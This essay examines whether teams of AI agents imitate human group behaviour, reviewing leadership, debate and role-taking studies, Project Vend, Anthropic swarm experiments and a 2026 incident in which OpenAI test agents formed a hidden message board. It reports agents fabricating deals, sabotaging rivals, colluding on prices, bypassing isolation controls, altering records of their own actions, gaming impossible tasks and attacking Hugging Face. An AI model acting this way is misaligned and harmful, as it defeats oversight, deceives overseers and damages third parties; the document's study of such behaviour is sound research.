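The researchers then built an agent to match each person, using small models from April 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 3.5. They added the open model Gemma 3 27B in an appendix. Each agent received that person's demographic profile and survey answers, including any experience of leadership. The agents read the transcript of the human group's discussion instead of holding their own, then rated their willingness, voted and did the survival task.

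Men and other participants did about equally well at the task, but men were more willing to lead. The table compares the human groups with the agents. The willingness gap is men's average rating minus everyone else's, and the loss is how far the elected leader's score fell below the best member's.

| Group | Male leaders, names visible | Male leaders, names hidden | Willingness gap, visible | Willingness gap, hidden | Loss, visible | Loss, hidden |
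|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65% | 55% | 1.20 | 0.82 | 14.5% | 10.7% |
| Gemini | 61% | 58% | 0.69 | 1.18 | 10.7% | 9.3% |
| GPT | 50% | 59% | 0.37 | 0.63 | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| Claude | 57% | 73% | 0.82 | 1.33 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemma | 58% | 55% | 0.88 | 1.17 | 12.5% | 11% |

Gemini's groups matched the human groups most closely. When names were visible, they elected the same individual as the matching human group 46 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. Like the human groups, they also lost more through peer-exclusion than through self-exclusion. Qian and colleagues say both Gemini and GPT mirror human behaviour, but this description fits GPT less well. GPT's groups agreed with the human groups' choices more often than chance, but they elected men exactly half the time, so they did not reproduce the overall preference for men.

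Claude suppressed the human pattern when names were visible and exaggerated it when they were hidden. With names hidden, it elected men in 72 of 99 groups, while people had elected men in 54 of them. Qian and colleagues suggest that visible identities prompt Claude to correct for bias, and that without them it relies on associations between leadership and men. They also report that Claude chose better leaders, but some of that result is probably an artefact of tied scores, because a group is unlikely to choose badly when several members are equally good. At least one man and one other member tied for the top score in 82 of Claude's 88 groups with visible names, compared with 32 of the 88 human groups.

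Gemma agents showed a gender difference on the survival task that the human participants didn't. The agents scored about 4.2 when they played men and 3.7 to 3.8 when they played anyone else, and the difference disappeared when the researchers removed the profiles. The agents seem to have imitated a stereotype about men and survival skills rather than how men and women actually perform.

One result in the willingness ratings is harder for the imitation account to explain. Hiding names narrowed the gap between men and others among human participants but widened it in all four models. The comparison is rough, because different people took part in the two conditions and nobody appears to have tested the change itself. Still, if the models had simply learned how people respond to anonymity, their gap should have narrowed too. The correction that Qian and colleagues propose to explain Claude's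 elections could also explain these ratings. If post-training taught the models to be careful when gender is visible, they would still have the human bias and would show more of it when names are hidden.

When the researchers removed the agents' profiles, the agents' choices no longer agreed with the human ones, even though the agents still had the transcripts. Agents in ordinary teams rarely have profiles that give them an age, a gender or past leadership experience, so they may not reproduce the human election at all.

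The elected leaders also never gave orders. They took a test on the group's behalf, so the study covers who becomes leader but doesn't examine whether the others would then carry out the leader's assignments.

### Comparing groups of agents with groups of people

In earlier experiments with 41 groups of four people, leaders used "we" more than the other members did and "I" less. "I" and similar words made up 4.3 percent of leaders' words and 5.6 percent of everyone else's. People don't plan this, and it doesn't help with the task, so an AI agent would have the same habit only if it imitated people.

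In *Are Human Interactions Replicable by Generative Agents?*, Deng and Mihalcea (2025) ran the same number of groups with agents. They told one agent in each group that it was the leader and had the final say, and asked the group to rank ways to improve a company's customer service. Of the 56 combinations of 14 models and four persona prompts, only four showed the human pattern for "I", and four showed it for "we". The Llama 3.1 models significantly reversed the pattern for "I".

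Some of the models could state the pattern correctly. When Deng and Mihalcea asked Llama 3.1 70B whether leaders or subordinates say "I" more, it answered correctly all six times, but its agents never talked that way. An agent can therefore state a fact about hierarchy without behaving accordingly, which is a problem for any argument that infers models' behavior directly from their training text.

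Pronouns are a demanding test, though. The human figures come from speech, in which about 20 percent of the words were pronouns, compared with about 7 percent for GPT-4o with one of the prompts. The agents may have been imitating how people write at work, as in a consultant's report, rather than how they talk in meetings, and that kind of writing may not contain the pattern.

Other comparisons followed whole groups over time. For *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected 29,417 messages from 2,792 people in the United States, who discussed subjects such as euthanasia and astrology in 797 groups of four. Each person privately rated their opinion, wrote short posts and chatted with each of the other three in turn, then rated their opinion again. The researchers gave agents the same people's demographic details, starting opinions and first posts, and let them continue the discussion.

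The agents' opinions converged more than the people's did, in private ratings as well as in public posts. Each agent also moved further towards its partner's view. If agents on a team adopt one another's goals, a general tendency to agree too soon, which is weaker in people, may be part of the reason. Agents that faithfully imitated human colleagues would more often agree in a meeting and then carry on as before.

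*Personas in Groups* compared people and agents playing *Dungeons & Dragons*, a game in which players act out characters in a shared story, and found a difference in the same direction as in the debates. The agents were more cohesive than the people and less creative, and simple persona prompts did not eliminate the difference. The human baseline was 985 games. The agents replayed seven games with the same characters, opening scene and order of turns. The games ran from 69 to 502 turns. Seven games is a very small sample, and the measures came from the text alone.

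Agents may also be too similar to one another. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), groups of up to 17 players made repeated guesses in a numerical coordination game. Some people kept the same guess for a whole game, more often in larger groups. This is a small but useful role when others are adjusting their guesses, but no agent took it, even in groups that mixed several models.

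At least one comparison did find a match. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026) added one person to groups of agents playing Werewolf, a party game in which a few players, the werewolves, secretly work against the rest. The good side won 7 of 10 games when the person was on it, and the werewolves won 8 of 10 when the person was a werewolf. Results from games among agents alone pointed in the same direction. This is weak support because each condition had only ten games and the rules assign every role.

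### What the mismatches mean

The mismatches count strongly against one version of the imitation account, in which a team of agents behaves much as the same number of people would. A weaker version claims only that agents imitate what people write about teamwork. People write little about the colleague who quietly ignored a decision, so an agent could imitate the written record accurately and still behave differently from people in a laboratory. Defending the weaker version requires checking the written record, for example by sampling a base model's continuations of such a discussion to see how it usually goes.

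A more specific reply is that models learn human group behaviour in pretraining and post-training distorts it. Binz and colleagues found that base models predict the behaviour of people working alone better than post-trained versions of the same models do. Qian and colleagues note that safety training can reduce biased output but make models less faithful to human behaviour. If this reply is right, agents should err towards agreeing too much, because developers train assistants to be agreeable. The agents in the debates and in *Dungeons & Dragons* did err in that direction.

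There is some evidence that models imitate people more closely when they are given detailed personas or trained on human data. In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (2023), agents with detailed political personas made more accurate estimates after exchanging answers, as human groups do. The effect weakened when the agents reasoned step by step or had less detailed personas, and fine-tuning on human data made the agents more humanlike on new questions. Chuang and colleagues had less success with fine-tuning, which made their agents' messages closer to human ones in length and wording but not in meaning or opinion.

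The imitation account may be especially weak for agents that reason step by step. Deng and Mihalcea found that GPT-4o agents used pronouns a little like humans do, but this resemblance disappeared when the agents had to reflect on the conversation and plan each speech. Today's agents reason a great deal before they act. If reasoning generally weakens human habits, they should imitate human teams less than the simple chat agents in most of these studies do.

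If, as the reply suggests, post-training made agents more agreeable than people, then post-training rather than the human text explains why they reach agreement so fast. The same could be true when an agent takes up a colleague's goal. To test this, researchers could repeat the debates with a base model. Chuang and colleagues included a version of Tulu 3 that had not yet been trained on human feedback, but its developers had already fine-tuned it on instructions, so it was not a base model.

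### The blazer and the paperclips

Two stranger cases show what a model does when the prompt leaves parts of a role undefined. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Willison's blog post, also called *Project Vend*, quotes the prompt, which told Claudius that it owned a vending machine and had to make a profit. The prompt gave Claudius a job that people normally do but no other details about the person doing it.

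The technology news site The Decoder reports that on 31 March 2025, Claudius imagined a deal with a non-existent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another supplier, and it later claimed to have signed contracts in person at the Simpsons' home address. The next day it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, "wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie". When staff told it this was impossible, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic tasked an AI with running a vending machine in its offices*. It then imagined a meeting at which security had explained its behaviour as an April Fools' joke, and went back to running the shop.

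Marks and colleagues attribute the blazer claim to the model drawing on human personas from its pretraining. That seems right, since nobody would have rewarded a shop agent for claiming to own a tie. But the episode isn't goal adoption, because no other agent or group gave Claudius the aim of delivering in person, the idea lasted about a day, and Claudius had no body to act on it with. The emails are more interesting because they show that the human persona influenced what the agent did as well as how it described itself. They had nothing to do with selling snacks, and they are what a worried employee might send after finding that somebody had tampered with their identity.

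Something similar happened later with a newer model. A staff member told Claudius that people were stealing from its fridge. Claudius asked this person to become its security officer and began to negotiate an hourly wage. When a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone, Claudius replied that the appointment would have needed the CEO's approval anyway. Nobody had asked Claudius to recruit staff, but it created a role for someone else and then appealed to a hierarchy. This is much closer to a workplace script than the blazer incident is, but it ended after a single objection, so it does not meet the definition of a lasting hierarchy.

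The paperclip goal came from a more artificial test. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants and wrote the start of its private reasoning for it: "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", reasoned briefly about how to hide this, and then gave an ordinary, helpful answer.

Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that any part of Claude's post-training would have encouraged the goal of turning the world into paperclips, a stock example in writing about the dangers of AI. They think the model looked for a secret that would suit an AI character and took this one from its training text. It was imitating AI characters here, and a story about human teamwork would not have supplied the same answer.

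The case is very weak evidence of a goal. The researchers' sentence already implied that a secret goal existed, so the model only had to complete it, and nothing in the answer helped produce paperclips. A model with a real, well-hidden goal would have given the same answer, so the test needs to give the model a chance to act. Researchers could remove their sentence, have the same agent order office supplies, and see whether it spends the budget on paperclips when its user needs printer ink.

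Still, the continuation shows how a model can fill a gap in a text with a goal. A team's message board could contain similar gaps, such as an announcement that the group has a mission with no explanation of what it is. An agent might then make up a mission that fits its understanding of the scene, and other agents could read that message and act on it. The goal would then have passed between agents, and it would be meaningful to test whether they had adopted it by checking whether they persist in it, give up other things for it and carry it into new situations.

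### What a job title changes

Developers have given agents company roles for years. ChatDev, which like MetaGPT dates from 2023, organised its agents as the staff of a software company. Roles assigned in a prompt are poor evidence of what agents would do on their own, but they raise the question of whether a job title has any effect beyond that of the duties listed with it.

*Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?* (Zhu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate system, TaskWeave, to simulate a year at an IT company. The company has 15 agents in three tiers (a boss, managers and workers) and three departments. A yearly goal becomes quarterly, monthly and weekly plans, and the results go back up to inform the next plans. A fixed graph determines who may delegate to whom. For each piece of work, the software picks the agent whose role description fits best from those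 the graph allows.

The hierarchy in TaskWeave therefore comes from the harness. The titles have effects because the software uses the role descriptions to distribute work, and this would be true even if the model had never read about a manager. Titles and a chart of who reports to whom were also not enough to make a weaker model balance the work across roles. When Zhu and colleagues kept the roles the same and changed the model, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 spread the work across the 11 worker roles roughly as experts expected, while GLM-4-Flash overused some roles and neglected others. GLM-4-Flash eventually completed only 68 percent of the items in its weekly plans, compared with nearly 99 percent for Gemini.

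Studies that remove or replace agents in a team come closer to isolating the effect of an agent's job title. *Agents that Matter* (2026) reports that removing an agent lowered the team's success in 91 percent of cases. Removing the orchestrator or the agent that wrote the code caused some of the largest losses. But researchers could replace most agents with a different model, GPT-OSS-120B, with little effect on the team's success. An agent's position evidently mattered more than which model filled it. However, a position in these systems includes tools and a place in the flow of messages, so its importance doesn't show that the job title matters.

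*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers deleted parts of the agents' personas and changed nothing else. Removing the agents' beliefs changed one small model's accuracy in philosophy by as much as 24 percent, while removing their personalities changed the same model's accuracy by about 1 percent on average. The effects differed between models and subjects, but accuracy still rose and then fell as the team grew. Persona text can therefore affect agents' answers, but the effects had no consistent direction to compare with human behaviour, and the deleted text covered beliefs and personalities rather than job titles.

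A cleaner test would separate the title from the power. Suppose four copies of a model share a coding project. One has the title of lead, and one has the only permission to merge code into the finished product. In some runs these are the same agent, and in others they are different agents. The experimenters insert identically worded requests from each agent and record how often the others carry them out:

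| Sender of the request | Has no permission to merge | Has permission to merge |
|---|---|---|
| No title | 10% | 70% |
| Title of lead | 40% | 85% |

In these invented figures, the title raises compliance by 30 percentage points when the agent holding it has no special permission and by 15 when the agent does. The imitation account predicts a clear effect in the left-hand column, where the title gives the other agents no practical reason to comply. If roles come only from the harness, the two figures in that column should be about equal. They should also be close if agents comply out of learned obedience, because the wording of the request never changes. The experimenters should count finished work separately from polite replies, since agents might acknowledge a lead's request more often without doing more of the work.

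Anthropic ran an informal version of this experiment when it gave a boss to Claudius, an agent running a business out of a small fridge. The new agent, Seymour Cash, ran on the same underlying model and had the title of CEO, a tool for setting targets and the power to approve financial decisions. It wrote like a chief executive from the start. "Execute with discipline. Build the empire," it wrote at the end of one message to Claudius.

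The CEO agent's decisions were much softer. It turned down more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. On some nights the two agents had long exchanges about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the shop may have begun to make money in spite of its CEO. It says the two agents had the same weaknesses because they ran on the same model, and blames many of the project's problems on training to be helpful.

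The title seems to have changed how the CEO agent wrote more than how it made decisions. A model that learns from text would be prone to this, since executives' speeches are easier to find than records of the requests they refused. But Anthropic did not compare the CEO with an agent that had the same powers and a humbler title. It also changed the model and its tools, among other things, during the same phase, and requiring approval could have reduced the discounts whatever the approver's title.

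A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered custom T-shirts, hats and other merchandise so Claudius could concentrate on food and drink. Anthropic considers Clothius a more successful addition than the CEO and partly credits the clear separation of roles. Clothius also had design tools that suited its work, so it would probably have done just as well without a job title.

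## Experiments on teams without assigned roles

When agents divide into planners and checkers even though their prompt names no roles, the division must come from something else, such as the model's training, the task or a less visible feature of the harness. Three studies from 2026 let agents organize themselves. All three used post-trained models, so they can't show whether a habit came from pretraining or later training. But they do show which conditions make agents differ from each other, and some of those conditions fit one explanation better than another.

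### Seven models in a group chat

*Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* put seven models in one group chat: LLaMA 3.3 70B, LLaMA 4 Maverick, LLaMA 4 Scout, GPT-OSS 120B, GPT-OSS 20B, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 32B. Each agent's two-line system prompt gave it a neutral nickname, such as Agent-A, told it that it was in a group chat, and listed the other agents. The group also got a brief for an invented project. This was usually a food delivery app with a €50,000 budget and a three-month deadline, but in one series it was an open-air festival.

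An eighth agent was broken on purpose. It called a version of DeepSeek R1 that the hosting service had withdrawn, so it posted an error notice to the group on every turn.

The agents wrote 13,786 messages over 208 runs. Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each message and marked whether it did any of five things:

- said nothing of substance in under 15 words
- commented on the conversation itself
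- assigned a task to another agent by name
- named at least two specific technologies
- agreed with another agent by name

The study counted a label only if both judges gave it. The judges agreed well (a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and a person who labelled 609 of the messages agreed with Gemini almost as well. The judges also marked reactions to the broken agent, and the study analysed these separately.

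All five behaviours varied significantly between agents. To put a number on how much two agents differed, the study treated each agent's five rates as a vector and took the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}.$$

Suppose one agent assigns tasks in 40 percent of its messages and agrees in 10 percent, while another assigns tasks in 10 percent and agrees in 40 percent. Their similarity is $0.08/0.17 \approx 0.47$. Two agents with the same proportions score 1, even if one sends ten times as many messages. The measure can therefore miss a hierarchy in which one agent gives many orders and the others give few.

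The study then changed one part of the set-up at a time. Lower numbers in this table mean that the agents differed more.

| Condition | Mean similarity between agents |
|---|---|
| Mixed models with neutral nicknames (baseline) | 0.56 |
| List of other agents removed | 0.56 |
| Agent's own nickname removed | 0.68 |
| Real model names instead of nicknames | 0.77 |
| Eight copies of LLaMA 3.3 70B | 0.85 |
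| Empty system prompt | 0.89 |

The result for identical copies is the largest problem for the imitation account. If that account is right, small accidents, such as who posts first, should lead copies of a model into different roles. In this chat, those accidents had little effect. Averaging over the runs can't have hidden a different copy taking the lead in each one, because the effect size and p-value in the paper fit a test with one similarity score for each of 42 runs. Another possible explanation, though a weaker one, is that the study tried copies of only one model, which may simply be bland.

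If most of the variety comes from mixing models, some of it is probably style. Kimi K2 wrote unusually many short messages and comments on the conversation, but if it writes that way everywhere, calling that a role seems generous. The paper addresses this with a control in which each agent worked alone. Only 4.2 percent of the messages in the control showed any of the five behaviours, compared with 64.3 percent in the group. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because an agent working alone has no colleagues to assign tasks to or agree with. Naming technologies is better evidence because an agent can do it alone, yet it appeared in 39 percent of messages in the group and 4 percent in the control. So being in a group does change what agents write about. However, the study doesn't report whether each agent's behaviour stayed stable through a chat, as role-taking requires.

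Removing either line of the prompt alone made no significant difference, but removing both made the agents very similar. The experiment changed only the system prompt, so these agents presumably still had the project brief. If so, a budget and a deadline were not enough to make them differ, and they also needed some sign that each was one member of a group. This fits the idea of a script with slots, since an agent can't take a slot if it doesn't know that other slots exist.

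The effect of showing agents the models' real names is harder to interpret. When agents saw names like "GPT-OSS 120B", they all wrote more about technology and assigned work and agreed with each other less often. Perhaps such names are more typical of product comparisons than project meetings, so they cued a different kind of text. But the names also indicate each model's maker and size, and the experiment can't separate the effect of this information from that of the cue. Human names would have been a useful test. If agents assigned work more often with names like Maria and Tom than with names like Agent-A and Agent-B, that would be a fairly direct sign of imitation.

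The paper also claims that groups spontaneously compensate for a broken member. In the 21 baseline runs, the judges found 13 reactions to the broken agent. In eight of these, an agent only noted that it was missing. In two, an agent took over its work, and in three, an agent gave its work to others. Other agents therefore took over or were given the work five times in 21 runs, even though an error notice appeared on every turn. Reactions were more frequent in some other conditions, but the groups still did not reliably compensate for the broken agent.

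The content of the messages may be better evidence for imitation than the statistics. Maverick told another agent to "finalize the Stripe integration by Thursday" and elsewhere confirmed that it was available "for the weekly progress meeting every Friday at 2 PM". Most of these chats lasted 11 rounds, and the deadline, the meeting and the app were all fictional. An agent that divided work only because it helped would have no reason to agree to a meeting that would never happen. The brief described a three-month project, and the agents may have accepted that premise because developers train assistants to play along. But the prompt didn't mention a weekly meeting, which most likely came from knowledge of how people run projects.

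Assigned roles can't explain the differences, because the prompt gave none and no agent had a special job. The design can't distinguish imitation from learned obedience, since an agent that treats requests as instructions would also keep such a conversation going. It also can't test usefulness, because nobody measured whether the plans were any good. Both briefs were ordinary business projects, so the experiment doesn't show what the same seven models do with a problem that doesn't resemble work.

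### Five thousand names for a role

The second study, *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, measured the results of groups of 4 to 256 agents working on invented business tasks at four levels of difficulty. An easy task was to review the security of a software interface. A harder one was to plan a company's move to a new security system in phases that depended on each other. The hardest tasks, such as a fight over resources between the CEO, the legal department and the chief financial officer, had no single right answer.

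The study tried eight ways of organising the agents and gives detailed results for four:

| Protocol | How agents get their roles | Quality, 8 agents | Quality, 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Agents act in a fixed order, see all finished work so far, and pick a role or sit out | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Coordinator | One agent assigns roles, and the others work in parallel | 0.640 | 0.767 |
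| Broadcast | Agents announce the roles they intend to take, then decide | 0.510 | Not reported |
| Shared | Agents decide all at once, with a record of roles from earlier tasks | 0.503 | Not reported |

The groups of 8 used GPT-4.1-mini and did the two hardest levels. The groups of 16 used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and did the third level. Another language model gave each solution separate marks from 1 to 4 for accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. The quality score is the total divided by 16. The sequential groups still beat the coordinated ones by about 12 percent when DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5 replaced Claude.

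The paper concludes that developers should stop assigning roles, but its comparison changes two things at once. Agents in the sequential groups chose their own roles and also saw what the others had finished, while the coordinator's agents were assigned roles and worked without seeing each other's results. Agents under the shared protocol also chose their roles, but they came last and often duplicated each other's work. This suggests that seeing finished work mattered more than choosing roles. The paper didn't test a coordinator that assigns roles one at a time, after reading what the earlier agents have done.

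In a more direct comparison with 8 agents, Claude scored slightly higher without assigned roles than with fixed ones (0.594 against 0.574), while GLM-5 scored lower (0.519 against 0.574). This fits the explanation that agents take on roles because they are useful, since weaker models should be worse at working out which roles would help. The result would also fit a model that imitates roles without checking whether they suit the task.

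The study also counted the role names that agents invented. Across all their tasks, groups of 8 used 5,006 different names and groups of 64 used 5,010. In one sample of ten tasks, 16 Claude agents used 115. The agents took a new role for nearly every task, which is the basis for the paper's claim that the task switches on a role.

But the protocols, as the paper describes them, carried little from one task to the next that could keep an agent in its old role, except for the record of past roles under the shared protocol. In a separate experiment, agents accumulated skill profiles and got subtasks that matched them, and the paper reports that an index of role stability rose from 0.75 with 4 agents to 0.906 with 64. Whether agents keep a role may therefore depend on what information the harness stores about them. I give this result less weight because the paper also reports 75 and 91 percent,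 for the same group sizes, as the share of roles that were unique. That is different from stability, so it isn't clear what the index measured.

The names of these invented roles clearly change with the task, but they could still be modelled on human jobs. The paper prints almost none of the names (a chart shows them as coloured squares), although it mentions an agent that moves from "architect" to "analyst", and both are human jobs. A company planning the same security project would also look for a security architect. Since every task came from corporate life, a role that followed the task closely would look like a job whether or not the agents were imitating people.

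Researchers could label each agent's work by function. Five names for the same kind of checking count as five roles, so 5,006 names might cover a few dozen functions. Researchers could also give the agents work that no human profession does, such as merging the memories of fifty copies of one agent. If the agents still introduced themselves as programme managers and compliance officers, the names would be coming from human text rather than the task.

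Even then, this design couldn't show that agents take roles unprompted, because the harness's sequential protocol has each agent choose one.

The evidence on hierarchy is even weaker. The study measured depth as the longest chain of agents that depended on each other. Depth rose from 1.0 with 4 agents to 2.0 with 64, and from 1.22 on the easiest tasks to 1.56 on the hardest, with a dip to 1.06 in between. The paper describes this as at most two layers of management, but the study didn't count assignments, and an agent can build on a colleague's analysis without taking orders from that colleague. If anything, such short chains count slightly against imitation of a corporate organisation chart, since a company of 64 people would normally have several managers.

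Agents also sat out when they judged they had little to add. In one experiment, 38 of the 60 agents that contributed nothing had chosen to withdraw, and with 256 agents, about 45 percent were idle. People at work rarely say they aren't needed and leave, so it seems more likely that the agents withdrew because it was useful than because they were imitating people. However, the protocol had explicitly given them the option to withdraw.

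### Specialists and lookalikes at Anthropic

Unlike the LLaMA copies in the group chat, the 45 copies that Anthropic set to look for software vulnerabilities specialised, even though their prompts were identical. One possible reason is that they worked for longer. Each agent had its own virtual machine and built its own tools over a long run, so the copies' contexts had far more opportunity to diverge than in 11 rounds of chat. This is only a guess, because Anthropic mentions the specialisation in one sentence and doesn't report measuring it.

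It isn't clear that the specialisation saved any effort either. The swarm running on Mythos Preview found 266 vulnerabilities with 27 million tokens, while agents working independently found 21 with 6.5 million. But about half of the vulnerabilities the swarm found were outside the code the independent agents had been told to search. Within that code, the two methods used about as many tokens per vulnerability. They found only 12 of the same vulnerabilities, so the swarm was at least looking in different places.

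In other experiments, the copies behaved so similarly that they got in each other's way. Of 30 agents that started on a game at the same time, 18 created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". When the agents in a swarm had to work together and each make something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by simulating light) or a self-hosting compiler. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each other. Almost any human team would begin by asking who is doing what. If the agents had learned to do the same, an empty message board didn't prompt them to do it.

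The larger swarms also had an obvious problem that no agent solved by taking on a useful role. With 80 agents, those running on Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the shared code and those running on Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but most were never merged. Open-source projects handle this by having maintainers who decide which changes to merge. Anthropic doesn't report whether any agent tried to become a maintainer, but any that did failed to clear the backlog.

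In one experiment, the agents did make a mistake that people make. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision such as whom to hire. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong candidate, but each agent also had private facts, which favoured the right candidate when combined. Mythos 5's groups chose correctly about 85 percent of the time and the other models' groups between 17 and 36 percent, while a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Human groups fail in the same way because they keep discussing what everyone already knows. If agents imitate human teamwork, we would expect them to pick up unhelpful habits like this one. But an assistant trained to be agreeable would also give in to an apparent consensus, and Anthropic didn't test a base model or give people the same task.

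The agents also showed signs of assuming an office setting when they dealt with rivals. In the experiment where three agents had to rewrite the same software in different languages, none of them knew at first that the others existed. When they found their work overwritten, they started to sabotage each other, for example by disabling accounts and killing competing processes. One agent running on Mythos Preview considered locking the others out but worried that this could harm "real colleagues", though nobody had told it that it had any. This is an understandable inference from seeing other accounts on a work machine, but the agent still came up with the idea of human coworkers itself.

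Some commentators read the Anthropic study as showing how agents behave without cooperative training. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI trained its agents with a shared reward. It cites the lack of smooth cooperation among Anthropic's agents as a sign that intelligence alone doesn't produce teamwork. A commenter on the post goes further, saying that Anthropic's swarms never had multi-agent training.

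The study doesn't cover whether the models had such training, so it doesn't support the commenter's claim. The person who shared Anthropic's study on the same forum guessed the opposite, that Anthropic does train its models to cooperate, after reading how well Mythos 5 settled its conflicts. Both people were guessing, because the training hasn't been disclosed.

The results also don't show that agents are generally bad at cooperating. In a pricing game, agents told to maximise their own profits began to collude almost immediately when they had a private channel, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Without a channel, they matched each other's prices exactly on a public board. In the rewriting experiment, 98 percent of Mythos 5's runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The LessWrong post's narrower point is better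 supported, since Anthropic also concludes that coordination doesn't come naturally with intelligence.

Every model got the same prompts and tools, so these differences come from the models and not the harness. But the study can't show which part of a model's training causes them. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.6 may differ in their pretraining text, their training as assistants and their experience working with other agents, and any of these could explain why one negotiates and the other fights.

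### A task on which the usual team does worse

None of these studies let agents organise themselves on a task where the experimenters already knew that a human-style team would do worse. Adding such a task is the smallest change that would show whether agents take on roles because they imitate human teams or because roles help with the task.

A Google DeepMind paper, described in Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams*, found that a team's success depends less on how difficult a task is than on whether it splits into independent parts. An experiment could therefore use a task that doesn't split, but a team may be only a little slower at it, and the agents might never notice. A task where the usual team loses something valuable would be better.

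Take four agents with a hard programming puzzle. A program checks every answer at once, wrong answers cost nothing, and the group succeeds if any answer passes. Each agent has enough tokens for one full attempt, which succeeds with probability 0.3. If all four try separately and their attempts are independent, the group succeeds with probability

$$1 - 0.7^4 \approx 0.76.$$

If four agents form an ordinary software team, with a planner, a programmer, a tester and a reviewer, they make one attempt between them. To do as well as four separate attempts, their teamwork would have to raise that attempt's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.76. The tester and the reviewer can't raise it much, because the checking program already does most of their job.

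Copies of one model won't make fully independent attempts, as the 18 identical branch names suggest. Suppose that half the time all four agents make essentially the same attempt and succeed or fail together. The group's chance is then

$$0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.76 = 0.53,$$

which still beats a single attempt, but by less. Experimenters should therefore measure the difference first. They would force some groups to work separately and others to work as a team, and keep only the puzzles on which working separately clearly wins. They can't take this for granted, because structure sometimes helps. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each served a different user and found that a designated leader, together with clearly stated priorities, improved results when the agents shared a budget.

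The experimenters would then let new groups organise themselves. The prompt would explain the scoring but name no roles, and the agents would see their score after each puzzle. A second set of groups would get the same opening text but a job that, unlike the puzzles, goes faster when they split it. If agents divide work because it is useful, they should do so in the second set and soon stop in the first. If they are imitating human teams, they should keep appointing reviewers in both, even as their scores fall.

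Agents might also form a team because they wrongly expect a team to score higher. To check, the experimenters can ask each agent privately, before the group meets, whether working together or working separately would score higher. If an agent answers "working separately" and then offers to review another agent's code, that mistake doesn't explain the offer.

An agent that takes on a role without being assigned one might still be going along with whoever spoke first, as an obedient helper would. To test this, the experimenters should write the opening message themselves in half of the groups and propose that each agent attempt the task separately. Obedient agents would follow the proposal. If agents agreed to it but still drifted back to having one own the work and another review it, their behavior would be much harder to explain without imitation, unless their developer had trained them in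 teams where that arrangement earned a reward.

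## The organisation agents formed in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent has to exploit one specified flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI intended every agent to work alone. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 of them met on a message board that one agent had improvised, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files to one another. The agents bypassed the controls isolating them and altered some records of their own actions. About 700 agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

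Nobody gave these agents roles, and there were far more of them than in any of the experiments on self-organising teams. Each agent also had its own task, so helping others could hinder its own work. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators recalls considering a much simpler explanation, that the evaluation had involved teams from the start.

The agents had a lot in common. About 95 percent ran on a single research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were also stuck on the same kind of problem. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents were looking for a way to pass tasks that seemed impossible to solve honestly, and a trick that worked for one agent would probably work for the others.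 Because they already shared this aim, they could cooperate without adopting anyone else's.

### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI examining the contents of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning. They estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90 percent of what agents did on the board. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. The agents that did the reading overlooked data, reported differences between datasets that didn't exist, and often sided with the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues worry that the resulting summaries exaggerate how well the agents in the incident coordinated, which is the most important point here and the one with the weakest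 evidence.

OpenAI let the investigators publish only thirty excerpts of raw reasoning, so they had to paraphrase the rest. OpenAI also removed some information about how it had trained the main model. The investigators could describe the organisation in detail, but they couldn't run experiments that might show why it formed, because OpenAI had shut down the model and their remit excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training.

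### From a request for help to a handover

The agent that founded the board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It had concluded the task was impossible and noticed other agents using the same software service, so it left a message asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. They often understood messages that seemed far too short to make sense alone, perhaps because they were copies of the same model working on similar tasks. The founder apparently didn't realise it had started this. It thought many agents had discovered messaging at once, and it called them a collective.

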